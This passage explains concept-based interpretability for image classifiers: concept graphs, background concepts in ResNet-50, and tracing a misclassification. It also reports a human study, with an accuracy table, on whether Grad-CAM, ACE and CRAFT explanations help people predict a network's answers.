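To check the links, the researchers averaged the link strengths along all the routes from a group to the class label. Groups with stronger routes tended to have higher class scores when the researchers gave the network only their segments. This somewhat supports the links, but the researchers added up the scores of all the segments in a group, so a large group could have a high total just because of its size.

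In the last layers, the networks typically had about two groups per class, one for the object and one for its background. The background groups were also strongly linked to the label. For tow trucks, more than half the late groups in a ResNet-50 showed mainly background, compared with one group in a transformer. Edited photographs could test whether the ResNet-50 would fail on a tow truck in an unusual place.

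The links can also help trace a mistake. A ResNet-50 labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars were closest to groups for tricycles, but the background and the folding hood were closest to groups for rickshaws, from the second of the four layers onwards. Kowal and colleagues say this may have caused the error. Removing the hood from the photograph and checking whether the label changes would test this. Building such a graph took 15 minutes on average for four layers and 36 hours for all layers, so it makes sense to start with a few layers.

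### Whether explanations help people predict the network

If a group describes something the network uses, people who have seen the group should predict the network's answers better. Fel and colleagues tested this with an existing benchmark that had recruited 1,150 online participants. People studied images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The benchmark's three tasks use a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that makes complicated mistakes with kit foxes and red foxes.

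The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions. Grad-CAM is a heatmap of the regions that influenced an answer.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, example pictures only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with maps for each image | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

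CRAFT helped a great deal with the huskies and wolves, where one bias explains many of the answers. Showing people where each concept appears, in addition to example pictures, raised their scores by almost 10 percentage points. With the leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the best heatmap method, which reached about 85%. With the foxes, no method clearly helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation. Explanations may be most useful when the network follows a simple rule and least useful for complicated errors, which are harder to find without help.

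The results for ACE show that a clear group isn't necessarily a useful one. In Ghorbani and colleagues' own experiment, about 30 people looked for the one segment in six that didn't belong with the others. They were right 99% of the time, slightly more often than with concepts labelled by hand. In the benchmark, the same method improved predictions by only 3 percentage points for leaves and by 9 for huskies and wolves. The two experiments used different networks and images, but they also measured different things, because people can recognise what a set of segments has in common without knowing how much it affects the network's answer.
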